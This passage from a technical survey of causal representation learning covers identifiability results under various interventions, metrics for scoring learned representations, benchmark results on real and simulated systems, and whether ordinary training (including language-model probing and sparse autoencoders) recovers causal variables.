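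Each of these two terms has rank one, so their difference has rank at most two. If the variable has no causes, its row has a single nonzero entry both before and after, so the two terms are multiples of the same matrix and their difference has rank one.

In the example, suppose one experiment reduces the variance of $S_1$ to 1/4, and another replaces the rule for $S_2$ with pure noise, $S_2 := U_2$. The two differences are

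$$\begin{pmatrix} 12 & -6 \\ -6 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} -8 & 5 \\ 5 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The learner knows these matrices but not $B$, $H$ or the targets of the experiments. The first matrix has rank one, so the first experiment changed a variable without causes. Its rows are multiples of $(2, -1)$, so this variable is $2X_1 - X_2$, which is indeed $S_1$. The second matrix has rank two, so the second experiment's target has a cause.

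Once the learner has set aside the direction that belongs to $S_1$, the second matrix determines the other variable, up to scale, as $S_2 + cS_1$ for some unknown $c$. A perfect intervention removes the influence of the target's causes, so this variable must be independent of $S_1$ in the second experiment. That is true only for $c = 0$, which gives $S_2 = X_2 - X_1$. Regressing $S_2$ on $S_1$ in the original data then gives the strength of the arrow, which is 1.

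With more variables, the learner repeats these steps. It first finds all the experiments with a difference of rank one, which reveal the variables without causes, and removes those variables' directions. The differences that now have rank one are those from experiments on variables whose causes have all been found. Continuing in this way puts the variables in causal order.

Squires and colleagues prove that one perfect intervention on each latent variable, together with data from before any intervention, identifies the variables (up to order and scale), the graph and the targets. Soft interventions give the same ordering, but the last step fails because $S_2$ still depends on $S_1$. The learner then finds only which variables are upstream of which, and each variable may remain mixed with its causes. Soft interventions that change only the noise level don't qualify, because they just rescale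 a row and always give a difference of rank one.

In the worst case, this number of interventions is also necessary. Suppose we had only the experiment on $S_1$. We could then replace $S_2$ with $S_2 - S_1$, which is the noise $U_2$. This noise is independent of $S_1$ both before and after the experiment, so a model with no arrow fits the data exactly. If we had only the experiment on $S_2$, the difference of rank two would at least reveal the arrow. When the $d$ variables are already measured, $d - 1$ interventions are enough to find the graph in the worst case, so having to find the variables as well requires one extra intervention.

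### Fewer environments

Running one experiment per variable is expensive in systems with thousands of variables, such as the genes in a cell. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that, for $d$ latent variables, a number of environments proportional to $\log d$ is enough if each experiment changes many latent variables at once.

In their model, an intervention switches a latent variable off, so that it no longer varies. For any two variables, there must be one environment in which the first is off and the second is on, and another in which the reverse is true. Six latent variables need only four environments, because four environments form six pairs and each variable can be off in a different pair. With 20 environments, the scheme covers 184,756 variables if each is off in a different set of ten.

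Each latent variable that is on contributes one direction in which the measurements can vary. In the scheme with six variables, if variable 1 is off in environments 1 and 2, it is the only variable that is on in both environments 3 and 4, so its column of the mixing matrix is the only direction those two environments share. The learner can work out the targets from how many directions different environments share, so it doesn't need to know them beforehand.

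The method finds the graph from two further datasets without interventions, whose noise levels must differ by a different ratio for each variable. Even if the latent variables were observed and the intervention targets known, finding the graph would take a number of interventions proportional to $\log d$ in the worst case, so the number this method uses can be reduced by at most a constant factor.

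Lee and colleagues also give guarantees for limited data, which most identifiability results lack. With $n$ observations of $p$ measurements, the typical error in a column of the mixing matrix is at most proportional to $\sqrt{r\log(pn)/n}$, where $r$ is the largest number of latent variables that are on in any one environment. Four times as much data therefore roughly halves the error. The only earlier result they know of covers interventions on one variable at a time, and its error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Their method recovers the whole graph with probability at least $1 - 1/(pn)$, provided no arrow is weaker than a threshold that shrinks as $n$ grows.

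These results assume linear mixing without measurement noise. They also assume that interventions switch variables off completely, which is demanding. If a gene kept 5% of its activity and still varied, its direction would remain in the data, and the exact counting argument would fail.

### Soft changes and nonlinear mixing

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* allows smooth, invertible mixing and nearly any kind of environment, but it requires many environments. The changes between environments may be soft and may affect several variables at once, and the learner doesn't know which variables are affected. The main result assumes that each latent variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise.

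Its proof finds the last variable in the causal order first. If $S_i$ affects no other latent variable, it appears in the log-density only through the term

$$-\frac{[s_i - f_i(pa_i)]^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

The second derivative of this term with respect to $s_i$ is the constant $-1/\sigma_i^2$, so all third derivatives that involve $s_i$ at least twice are zero. These derivatives are generally nonzero for a variable with nonlinear effects on others. Earlier work used only second derivatives, which show whether two variables are directly related but not always the direction of the relation.

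The method recovers the complete graph, but it recovers each variable only up to a mixture with its "surrounding parents", which are causes of the variable that also directly cause everything it directly causes. In the model with altitude, temperature has no effects, so altitude is automatically a surrounding parent of temperature, and the learner might still return sea-level temperature. The theorem also requires at least eight environments for two latent variables with one arrow, while the linear method with perfect interventions needs three.

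The same paper compares earlier results for soft changes. The table below adds the results for perfect interventions and for switching variables off.

| Changes between environments | Mechanisms | Mixing | Variables recovered up to a mixture with | Graph recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect intervention per latent variable | linear | linear | nothing | complete |
| Several variables switched off at once | linear | linear | nothing | complete |
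| One soft intervention per latent variable | linear | linear | direct and indirect causes | which variables are upstream of which |
| One soft intervention per latent variable | nonlinear | linear | surrounding parents | complete |
| One soft intervention per latent variable | nonlinear | polynomial | direct and indirect causes | which variables are upstream of which |
| Soft interventions with known targets | general | general | surrounding parents | complete |
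| General environments | general | general | certain neighbours | undirected |
| General environments | nonlinear, with added Gaussian noise | general | surrounding parents | complete |

Nonlinear mixing is difficult even with perfect interventions. If an experimenter holds $S_1$ at zero, the learner could look for a function of the data that is constant in this environment and varies elsewhere. $S_1$ meets this condition, but so does $S_1 \times S_2$. Kartik Ahuja and colleagues excluded such products by assuming that the mixing function is a polynomial, which lets a learner first recover the latent variables up to a linear mixture. Other results allow general mixing but require two interventions on each variable and assume the learner knows which ones share a target. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments* points out that this amounts to knowing the targets, apart from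 the numbering of the variables.

### Pairs, views, time and labels

Besides experiments that change the distribution, a learner can use pairs of related observations. For example, a camera might photograph a scene before and after a finger pushes a cube. Anything the push didn't affect, such as the colour of the table, has exactly the same value in both pictures. By looking for coordinates that match in every pair, the learner can recover the unchanged variables as a block. With several kinds of push, each leaving different things unchanged, it can divide the scene into smaller blocks.

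Such pairs are hard to get in biology, because measuring the genes in a cell usually destroys the cell. It is more practical to measure the same cell with two instruments at once. Here too, the learner recovers the latent variables that both views share.

In a time series, the past can take the place of a second view. If two sources are independent, the present value of one is independent of the other's past values. The percentile trick makes variables independent at a single moment, but generally not across all these delays. In 2017, Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka proved that sources that depend strongly enough on their own past are identifiable, up to the order of the sources and a rescaling of each that preserves or reverses the ranking of its values. The result requires the sources to be independent of one another, so it doesn't cover variables that cause each other.

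Causal methods for time series usually let the past of one variable affect the present of another. Many of them assume that mechanisms switch suddenly from one state to another. In *TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026), mechanisms can change gradually, as when a person speeds up from walking to running. At each moment, the matrix of causal effects is a weighted average of a few basic ones:

$$W(t) = \sum_k \alpha_k(t)\,W^{(k)}, \qquad \alpha_k(t) \geq 0, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k(t) = 1$$

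Fan and colleagues prove that the latent variables are identifiable up to order and a monotonic rescaling, and they bound the error in the weights $\alpha_k(t)$. The learner needs separate labelled training data for each basic mechanism, and the mixing function must be invertible. Their sufficient condition allows at most $d + 1$ basic mechanisms for $d$ latent variables.

Labels and other side information can also serve as the environment. If the latent variables are independent given the label, and their distributions differ enough between labels, the learner can use the log ratios from the earlier example for many pairs of labels, which gives it many constraints on the same unknown function.

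### One principle behind many results

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that most of these methods do the same thing. The learner knows that certain datasets have something in common, and looks for coordinates that preserve it without losing information. Only the thing in common differs:

| Data | What stays the same for the unaffected variables |
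|---|---|
| Pairs and simultaneous views | their exact values |
| Interventions | their distribution |
| Time series with actions | their distribution given the previous moment |
| Several tasks | their relevance to all the tasks |

Yao and colleagues' main theorem is that a learner that enforces these constraints recovers each unaffected group of variables as a block, provided the change is strong enough that including any affected variable would break the match. Variables that never belong to an unaffected group generally can't be recovered. Yao and colleagues derive 30 earlier identification results from their framework, but it doesn't cover the line of work that builds on ICA with side information.

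In their view, the thing in common need not be causal. They tested this on a chain $S_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow S_3$ by replacing $S_2$ with an unrelated random number while $S_3$ kept responding to the old value of $S_2$, a change that no experimenter could make. This "nintervention" leaves the distributions of $S_1$ and $S_3$ unchanged. An existing method for interventions still recovered $S_1$ and $S_3$ as a block. The block explained 86% of the variance of $S_1$ and 87% of that of $S_3$, compared with 6.5% for $S_2$.

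Finding the variables and finding the causal arrows between them are separate problems, and only the second needs assumptions about causation. This weakens one argument for causal representation learning. It also makes finding the variables easier, since researchers can use any regularity they know about, causal or not.

A second framework, by Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, starts from the log ratios between conditions and asks when they also determine the data under conditions nobody has tried. In the running example, each condition multiplies a baseline distribution of the latent variables $c$ by $\exp\langle f(a), c\rangle$, where $f(a)$ describes the effect of condition $a$. If the effects of two drugs simply add up in $f$, it follows that

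$$p(x \mid \text{both drugs}) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{drug 1})\;p(x \mid \text{drug 2})}{p(x \mid \text{no drug})}$$

This prediction uses only the distributions of the measurements, so it doesn't require identifying the latent variables. It fails if the drugs interact.

### Assumptions that the data cannot check

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about a process that nobody observes, though some of these assumptions have testable consequences. For example, a difference of rank three would show that an experiment changed more than one mechanism, and Squires and colleagues describe a statistical test for the assumption that each experiment changes only one.

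Other assumptions cannot be tested with the data. Suppose the second experiment in the worked example was an imperfect intervention that only halved the effect of $S_1$, so that $S_2 := 0.5S_1 + U_2$. A learner who assumes a perfect intervention looks for the variable that is independent of $S_1$ in that experiment and finds $S_2 - 0.5S_1$. In the original data, this variable equals $0.5S_1 + U_2$, so the learner reports an arrow of strength 0.5 instead of 1. The learner's model fits all three datasets exactly, so only knowledge of the experiment itself, such as how a drug works, could reveal the mistake.

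### Noise, hidden objects and the number of variables

Most of the theorems assume that the observation loses no information. Measurement noise breaks this assumption. Forré proves that the mixing matrix of a linear model is still identifiable under Gaussian noise of any covariance, if the matrix's columns are linearly independent and no source contains an independent Gaussian component. But knowing the matrix doesn't give the value of a latent variable in a particular case, because the noise in that case is unknown and can't be subtracted.

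Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026), in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, therefore estimate the latent values instead of trying to recover them exactly. They use a classical result, Tweedie's formula. If $y$ is a latent value plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $f$ is the density of $y$ over the whole dataset, the best estimate of the latent value is

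$$y + \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dy}\log f(y)$$

If the latent variable and the noise are both Gaussian with variance 1, this gives $y/2$. The average squared error is then 0.5, half the latent variable's variance, and more data won't reduce it. Wu and colleagues apply the formula to several latent variables at once, but they assume that the causal graph and the intervention targets are known and that the columns of the mixing matrix are orthogonal.

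An object hidden behind another is a harder case than noise. If two scenes give the same picture, no method can determine from that picture which scene it shows. A video may help, because earlier frames can show the object before it was hidden.

The number of latent variables is easy to find in the linear case without noise, where it equals the rank of the covariance matrix. Noise in every measurement gives that matrix full rank, so an analyst has to decide which directions of small variance to ignore. A variable that never changes in the training data, such as lighting that is the same in every picture, does not affect the covariances, so the data give no reason to include it.

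### Choosing the level of description

The theorems all assume that one list of true variables $S_1, \ldots, S_n$ lies behind the data, but there are often several good lists. For a basin with separate hot and cold taps, the natural variables are hot flow and cold flow, while for a single-lever mixer tap they are total flow and temperature. Each pair determines the other, and the water obeys the same physics in both cases.

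People in the first house often change the hot flow alone, while people in the second often change the temperature alone. A method that looks for variables that change one at a time will find the taps in the first house and the lever's two movements in the second. Both answers are correct for the interventions in their own data, so the theorems don't identify one set of variables that is right for every purpose.

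Descriptions can also differ in detail. A gas can be described by its temperature and pressure or by the positions and speeds of its molecules. In 2017 Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a test for whether a coarse causal model is consistent with a detailed one. Intervening in the detailed model and then summarizing the result must give the same distribution as summarizing first and then making the corresponding intervention in the coarse model. Total cholesterol fails this test because its effect depends on which type of cholesterol changed. The temperature of a gas in a closed container passes because any way of heating the gas to a given temperature leads to the same pressure.

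When both levels pass, the measurements and available interventions determine which one a learner finds. A thermometer doesn't measure the speeds of individual molecules, and nobody can change the speed of just one. Using the level the learner finds is reasonable as long as future changes are of the same kind as those in the data. But if the hot-water supply in the house with the mixer tap loses pressure, that single fault changes both the total flow and the temperature.

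## How recovery methods perform on measured and simulated data

An identifiability theorem describes what a method would recover from unlimited data if its assumptions held and training found the best solution. To test what the method recovers in practice, researchers need data whose true causal variables they know. They hide those variables from the method, then compare them with the ones it learns.

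### Scoring a learned representation

The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each true variable with a different learned one, using the pairing $\pi$ that gives the highest total, and averages the absolute correlations:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\mathrm{corr}(S_i, \hat{S}_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

A score of 1 means that every learned variable is a rescaled copy of a true one. Lower scores are harder to interpret. For example, rotating two independent variables with equal variance by 45° mixes them completely but still gives a score of 0.71.

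Correlations between the true variables raise the score further. Suppose that a lamp's red and green levels, $R$ and $G$, have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, and that a method learns $R + 0.5G$ and $G + 0.5R$. By a formula that Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) derive in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, the MCC is

$$\frac{1 + 0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25 + \rho}}$$

This is 0.89 if the colours are independent and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the learned variables mix the colours in the same way in both cases.

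MCC can also be high when a representation has lost variables. In one test by Joshi and colleagues, a representation that kept only one of ten variables got a perfect score, because the calculation covered only matched pairs. Small samples can also inflate the score, because choosing the best pairing favors chance correlations. Random numbers scored 0.83 when there were half as many learned variables as samples. This effect is negligible with five learned variables and thousands of images.

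Some papers use the name "MCC" for a different formula. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines it as the average of the best $R^2$ for each true variable. A linear correlation of 0.5 would score only 0.25 on that scale, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

$R^2$ is the share of a true variable's variance that a regression on the learned variables explains. It is 0 if the regression does no better than guessing the average, and can be negative on new data. In the lamp example it is 1, because $R = [(R + 0.5G) - 0.5(G + 0.5R)]/0.75$. A perfect $R^2$ therefore means that the representation has kept the information, but it may still mix the variables.

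Checking whether a learned variable predicts only the true variable it is supposed to represent fails to detect mixing when the true variables affect one another, as Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*. They trained a model to recover one cause, and the learned variable predicted that cause with an $R^2$ of 0.998. It also predicted two of the cause's effects, with scores of 0.75 and 0.80. When they mixed a little of both effects into the learned variable, its $R^2$ for the cause was still 0.94, but its scores for the effects fell to 0.54 and 0.66, so the contaminated variable appeared less mixed than the original by this check.

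Their alternative, T-MEX, tests whether the learned variable depends on each true variable when the others are held fixed, and counts the results that differ from the expected ones. The average count over three tests was 0.12 for the original variable and 2.00 for the contaminated one.

Researchers usually score causal graphs by structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows that differ from the true graph. A graph can be correct even when the learned variables are not. Yao, Huang and colleagues simulated three learned variables, one of which mixed two true variables, and the discovery method LiNGAM still found the correct graph in 77% of cases.

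### The light tunnel

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) reports the most informative test on a real system. The test uses a light tunnel, a chamber in which a lamp shines through two rotating polarizing filters towards a camera. The five inputs are the lamp's red, green and blue levels and the angles of the two filters. Besides the camera images, the tunnel records the lamp's electric current, the measured filter angles, and visible and infrared light at three positions.

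The physics is simple. With the lamp's settings fixed, turning the filters makes the image brighter or darker in step with

$$\beta_0 + \cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the filter angles, and $\beta_0$ accounts for the light that gets through even crossed filters. The dimming depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the filters' frames reveal each angle separately. Different inputs therefore produce different images, apart from noise. A small network trained on 5,000 images labelled with the correct inputs predicted the inputs for new images with an $R^2$ of 0.976.

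The researchers chose the inputs using artificial causal models that met each method's assumptions, so the mixing function was the only part of the test that came from the real world. They also ran each method on a simulated version of the tunnel that had no noise and used a simple neural network to generate the images.

They tested three methods. The first, a contrastive method that Simon Buchholz and colleagues published in 2023, learns by comparing environments. It received 10,000 images from the unaltered system and 10,000 from each of five experiments that shifted the average of one input. The second, CITRIS, learns from a sequence of images and a record of which input someone changed at each step. It was trained on 80,000 images.

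| Method and score | Perfect score | Real tunnel | Simulated tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC | 1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive: errors in the graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average $R^2$ for the intended input | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: highest $R^2$ for a different input | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on simulated data, but on real data its graphs differed greatly across five runs. Its graph scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers specified how many arrows to keep. CITRIS failed on both the simulated and the real data.

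The third method looks for what two views of the same scene share. One view was the camera image. When the other was the lamp's current and the light readings in front of the second filter, the method recovered the three colour levels, with a typical $R^2$ of 0.7 to 0.9. The method failed when the other view was the reading from a filter's angle sensor. It should have recovered that angle, and this task looks easier because the reading is almost a perfect copy of the angle. The method's results were about the same on simulated data.

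None of the methods consistently recovered the inputs, and two of the three had trouble even with the simulated data. Gamella and colleagues also found the methods hard to reproduce. Public, tested code was often unavailable, and they needed the developers' help to run two of the methods. Small choices could make a large difference. For example, the contrastive method failed if the noise terms in the causal model had a nonzero mean, although this only shifts each variable by a constant. The researchers had reproduced the methods' original experiments and tried many training settings, so a simple bug or a poor setting is unlikely to explain the failures.

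A method that fails in such a simple system will probably fail in more complicated ones, but success in the tunnel wouldn't guarantee success elsewhere. *CIDER-FM* (2026) later used the data for an easier problem, predicting a light sensor's reading from the lamp's colour levels with the filter angles hidden. The colour levels are given, so this does not test whether a method can find them.

### CausalVerse

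Simulated scenes allow tests with more complicated images. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos of physical processes, robots, traffic and people in rooms. Its 24 scenes each have from three to more than a hundred known causal variables. The table shows average results for three scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder pressing on a spring, and light bending as it enters another material.

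| Method | MCC | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with the true variables | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Changes between environments | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Sparse mechanisms | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Several views | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |

Contrastive learning kept nearly all the information about the variables but didn't separate them. For the ball on the slope, its $R^2$ was 0.96 but its MCC was only 0.29. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only block recovery for this method and the one using several views. It is still a serious limitation for anyone who wants to change one variable at a time.

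Video was harder. Five methods for time series had MCC scores between 0.17 and 0.25 and $R^2$ scores between 0.49 and 0.65 on two scenes, one with falling objects and one with a robot.

### Changing the training task

Most causal methods combine a constraint on the latent variables with an ordinary training task, usually reconstructing the input. Li and colleagues kept the constraint fixed and changed the task. For video, they used the robot scene, which has 57 variables, and required the latent variables to follow a model of how each moment depends on earlier ones. For images, they used the ball on the slope, which has seven variables, and a constraint based on changes between environments.

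| Task | Video: MCC | Video: $R^2$ | Images: MCC | Images: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the input | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Fill in hidden parts | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Classify into learned clusters | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Predict the next frame | 0.24 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Reconstruct intermediate features | 0.08 | 0.69 | – | – |
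| Remove added corruption | – | – | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Predict another view | – | – | 0.44 | 0.91 |

Contrastive learning performed best in both experiments. The network had to pick the features of the actual next frame from a set of candidates in the video experiment, and match different views of the same scene in the image experiment. Reconstructing intermediate features did badly, perhaps because every video model already had a similar term in its objective.

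The best task also depends on the constraint. Filling in hidden parts lowered the MCC in both of these experiments, but in a third, with a constraint that favoured sparse effects on the image features, it raised the MCC from 0.40 to 0.43, and removing corruption raised it to 0.47. The tables don't show how much scores vary between runs, so these small differences may not mean much, though the gap between 0.08 and 0.36 on video is more convincing.

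The MCC scores for ordinary reconstruction are close to those Chen and colleagues report for the same base methods and scenes. On the robot videos, for example, the MCC scores are 0.25 and 0.24. The $R^2$ scores differ more, at 0.82 and 0.64, which is another reason not to compare $R^2$ values across papers.

### Genes and ants

Biologists can switch thousands of genes on or off and measure the effects in individual cells, which gives them the many interventions that the theorems require. In 2023, Jiaqi Zhang and colleagues used a causal representation method for soft interventions to predict the effect of changing two genes together. Nobody knows the true latent variables in a cell, so researchers can score such predictions but cannot check whether the method recovered those variables.

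The predictions also need to be compared with a simple baseline. If changing gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units on a logarithmic scale, and changing gene B lowers it by 0.5, an additive baseline sums the two effects and predicts a rise of 1.5 when both change. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared seven deep-learning models of gene perturbation with simple baselines like this one, and none did better. The study didn't test the identifiability theorems, but it shows that a causal method has to beat simple baselines as well as other neural networks before its predictions count as evidence for the variables it has learned.

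An experiment with ants allows a more direct check of whether a representation is good enough to answer a causal question. Biologists randomly exposed some ants to a treatment and filmed them in groups of three to see whether the treatment changed how often they groomed one another. People labelled only some of the videos, so a classifier had to label the rest.

A more accurate classifier can give a worse estimate of the effect of exposure. Suppose that ants groom in 20% of frames whether or not they are exposed. One classifier labels every frame of unexposed ants correctly, but labels 10% of the frames in which exposed ants aren't grooming as grooming. It is right 96% of the time, but its estimated grooming rates are 20% for unexposed ants and 28% for exposed ants, which suggests an effect that doesn't exist. A classifier that makes this mistake in both groups is right only 92% of the time,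 but its estimate is 28% for both, which correctly shows no effect.

Yao, Huang and colleagues trained 2,400 classifiers on these videos and used T-MEX to test whether their predictions depended on the treatment once the ants' true behaviour was fixed. Among classifiers with more than 80% accuracy, those that failed the test had significantly larger errors in the estimated effect ($p = 0.0047$). Passing doesn't guarantee a correct estimate. If exposure raised grooming from 20% to 40%, the second classifier would report 28% and 46%, a difference 2 points too small. The experiment also concerns one behaviour that people had already defined, so it doesn't show that a method can discover such variables.

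### Assumptions, optimization and sample size

The gap between theorem and practice could come from violated assumptions, from training that doesn't find the best solution, or from too little data. The evidence for violated assumptions is the most direct. In CausalVerse, the method that uses changes between environments needs at least $2n + 1$ environments, where $n$ is the number of latent variables that vary between them, but the benchmark supplied only four. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough environments, the MCC clearly improved. In a separate test on images of people in rooms, giving the method wrong environment labels lowered its $R^2$ to −6.8, far worse than guessing the average.

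The contrastive method did well on simulated images of the light tunnel and badly on real ones, which also suggests a violated assumption. Gamella and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the method assumes a noiseless mixing function. But their simulator also smooths out some of the reflections from the filter frames, so noise isn't the only difference. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would separate the two explanations.

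Violated assumptions don't so easily explain the failure to recover the filter angles from two views. The same image network could extract the angles, since it predicted them with an $R^2$ of 0.993 when trained on the correct answers. But it didn't learn to extract them when trained to match the angle sensor, even in the simulation without noise. This suggests an optimization problem, although Gamella and colleagues can't rule out the network's design or the amount of data as causes. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that the training objective matters, because all tasks within each experiment used the same data and causal constraint.

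Sample size is the least tested explanation. The contrastive method has to detect which latent variable an experiment changed, and noise makes this statistically harder, so 10,000 images per experiment may be too few. Although 5,000 images were enough for a network with the correct answers, learning without those answers is harder. Running the same method on increasing numbers of images from the tunnel would show whether more data helps.

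## Whether ordinary training already learns causal structure

Methods designed to recover causal variables often fail to separate them, even in simple simulated scenes. These failures would matter less if large models trained only to predict already learned as much causal structure as they need. Relying on such training is the strongest alternative to building the structure in.

Saying that a model has learned causal structure can mean that a causal variable can be decoded from the model, that the model uses the variable, or that it would correctly predict the effect of an intervention. People often treat evidence for the first as evidence for the second or third. Suppose a network predicts the next frame in videos of a ball rolling down a slope. Researchers might be able to decode the slope's angle from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, by fitting a simple regression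 known as a probe. The network might still not use the angle, because it could predict the next frame by continuing the ball's recent motion. Even a network that does use the angle may predict wrongly when somebody tilts the slope halfway through, if that never happened in the training videos.

### Why ordinary training can recover latent variables

The theory behind the rival view is mostly about decodability. In contrastive learning, a network learns to distinguish related pairs of observations, such as two crops of one photograph, from unrelated pairs. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* that contrastive learning can undo the mixing function up to a rotation or reflection. They assume that the latent variables are spread evenly over a sphere, that the mixing function loses no information, and that the latent values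 behind a related pair are close together, following a particular bell-shaped distribution. The network measures how alike two observations are by the dot product of their representations. With unlimited unrelated examples, the training loss is lowest when this measure matches the true closeness of the latent values. The representation must then preserve every distance on the sphere, which only rotations and reflections do.

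In simulations with ten latent variables, a linear regression on the learned representation explained 99.4% of the latent variables' variance, compared with 67% for a regression on the raw observations. The figure stayed above 98% in eleven settings that violated the assumptions, but fell sharply when the latent values as a whole were more tightly clustered than the values within related pairs, because related and unrelated pairs then looked the same. Individual variables were harder to recover, with a mean correlation coefficient of only 44–60% in settings where a rotated version of the latent variables fitted the data equally well.

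Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, extended the result to ordinary classification. Suppose each class $c$ has a direction $v_c$, and the latent values $z$ of its members scatter around that direction with density proportional to $e^{\kappa \langle v_c, z\rangle}$, where $\kappa$ sets how tightly they cluster. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds of class $c$ against class $c'$ are $\kappa\langle v_c - v_{c'}, z\rangle$. A classifier normally ends in a linear layer, so its own log-odds are also a dot product, between its representation $f(x)$ and the difference of two weight vectors. If training succeeds perfectly, the two agree:

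$$\langle w_c - w_{c'}, f(x)\rangle = \kappa\,\langle v_c - v_{c'}, z\rangle$$

Each pair of classes gives one such equation. If enough classes point in different directions, the equations force $f(x)$ to be a linear function of $z$.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about directions, which implies that every latent variable affects the odds between some classes. If lighting had no bearing on any label, the equations wouldn't contain it, and a perfect classifier could discard it.

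In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear regression explained 99.8% of the latent variance with five variables, 97.2% with ten and 82.1% with twenty. With five variables and very tight classes, it explained only 65.5%. Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify objects in pictures. In one set of artificial images, a linear decoder could then predict the object's size from the network with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 from the pixels. In a set of real photographs, the correlations for the object's position along two axes were 0.83 and 0.71. But in another test on ordinary photographs, decoders could detect some features, such as whether a picture was unusually dark, even from networks with random weights, so decodability is weak evidence of learning unless researchers compare trained networks with untrained ones.

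For language models, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, consider training on next-token prediction, where a token is a word or part of one. They assume that discrete concepts $c$, such as topic or tense, generate the text, and that these concepts may affect one another in any way. Their theorem is that the representation of a text $x$ is approximately

$$f(x) \approx \mathbf{A}\,\big[\log P(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + \mathbf{b}$$

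where $c_i$ runs over every combination of concept values. This requires the text and its next token to determine the concepts almost completely. There must also be a set of tokens whose output weights differ in enough directions, but which hardly change the probabilities of the concepts when one replaces another. Tokens such as "he" and "she" change the probability of a concept a lot, so they would be poor members of that set.

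The formula doesn't mean that we can recover every concept from $f(x)$. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have over a billion combinations, while a representation has perhaps a few thousand numbers, so $\mathbf{A}$ has no inverse. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) shows that in supervised learning, the best encoders are linear in the latent variables if the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are latent variables. If it has fewer, identifiability generally fails and the encoders become nonlinear.

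Even when the map is linear and invertible, it can mix causes with their effects, and none of these theorems recovers the arrows between the variables. A successful probe also doesn't show which variables the model uses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) that several descriptions of a situation may be decodable from the same activations. For the board game Othello, probes gave different results depending on whether researchers coded the pieces by colour or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was, although both codings describe the same board.

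### Sparse autoencoders as causal representation learning

If activations are linear mixtures of concepts, the remaining problem is to unmix them. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, and they can use identifiability theory to work out when this hope is justified.

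Suppose a model stores three concepts in two numbers, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (2, 2) could mean that the third concept is present with strength 2, or that the first two are both present with strength 2. If only one concept can be present at a time, only the first reading is possible. More generally, if at most $k$ concepts are present at once, each activation has only one possible reading when every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent. Zhou and Klindt use a condition of this kind to prove that sparse dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, can recover individual latent variables even from a representation with fewer dimensions than variables. Their proof covers the case where the latent variables cause the labels.

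Texts often involve many concepts at once, so the assumption that each text involves only a few may fail. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) instead analyzes the differences between two texts' activations. A sentence and its French translation share most of their concepts, so only a few account for the difference. The paper proves that an autoencoder trained to explain each such difference with few concepts recovers the concept shifts, while an unconstrained autoencoder has no such guarantee. Causal representation learning uses paired images in a similar way.

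Liu and colleagues used their theorem to test sparse autoencoders. They trained a classifier for each of 27 yes-or-no concepts on word pairs that differ only in that concept, then looked for the autoencoder feature that best matched the classifier's probability. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four kinds of autoencoder they tried, on language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Their own variant, which allows for dependence among concepts, did best. As with the mean correlation coefficient, choosing the best match may inflate these scores. The language models are small and old, so the result may not carry over to autoencoders trained on current models.

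### Learning from records of other people's experiments

Passively collected data can include records of interventions and their results, so a model trained to predict such data can learn more than correlations. For example, if someone hides a neighbour's umbrella on random days and records the weather in a diary, anyone who reads the diary can learn that hiding umbrellas doesn't prevent rain. Scientific papers, repair manuals and accounts of debugging are full of such records. The common argument that prediction from passive data can only yield correlations overlooks them.

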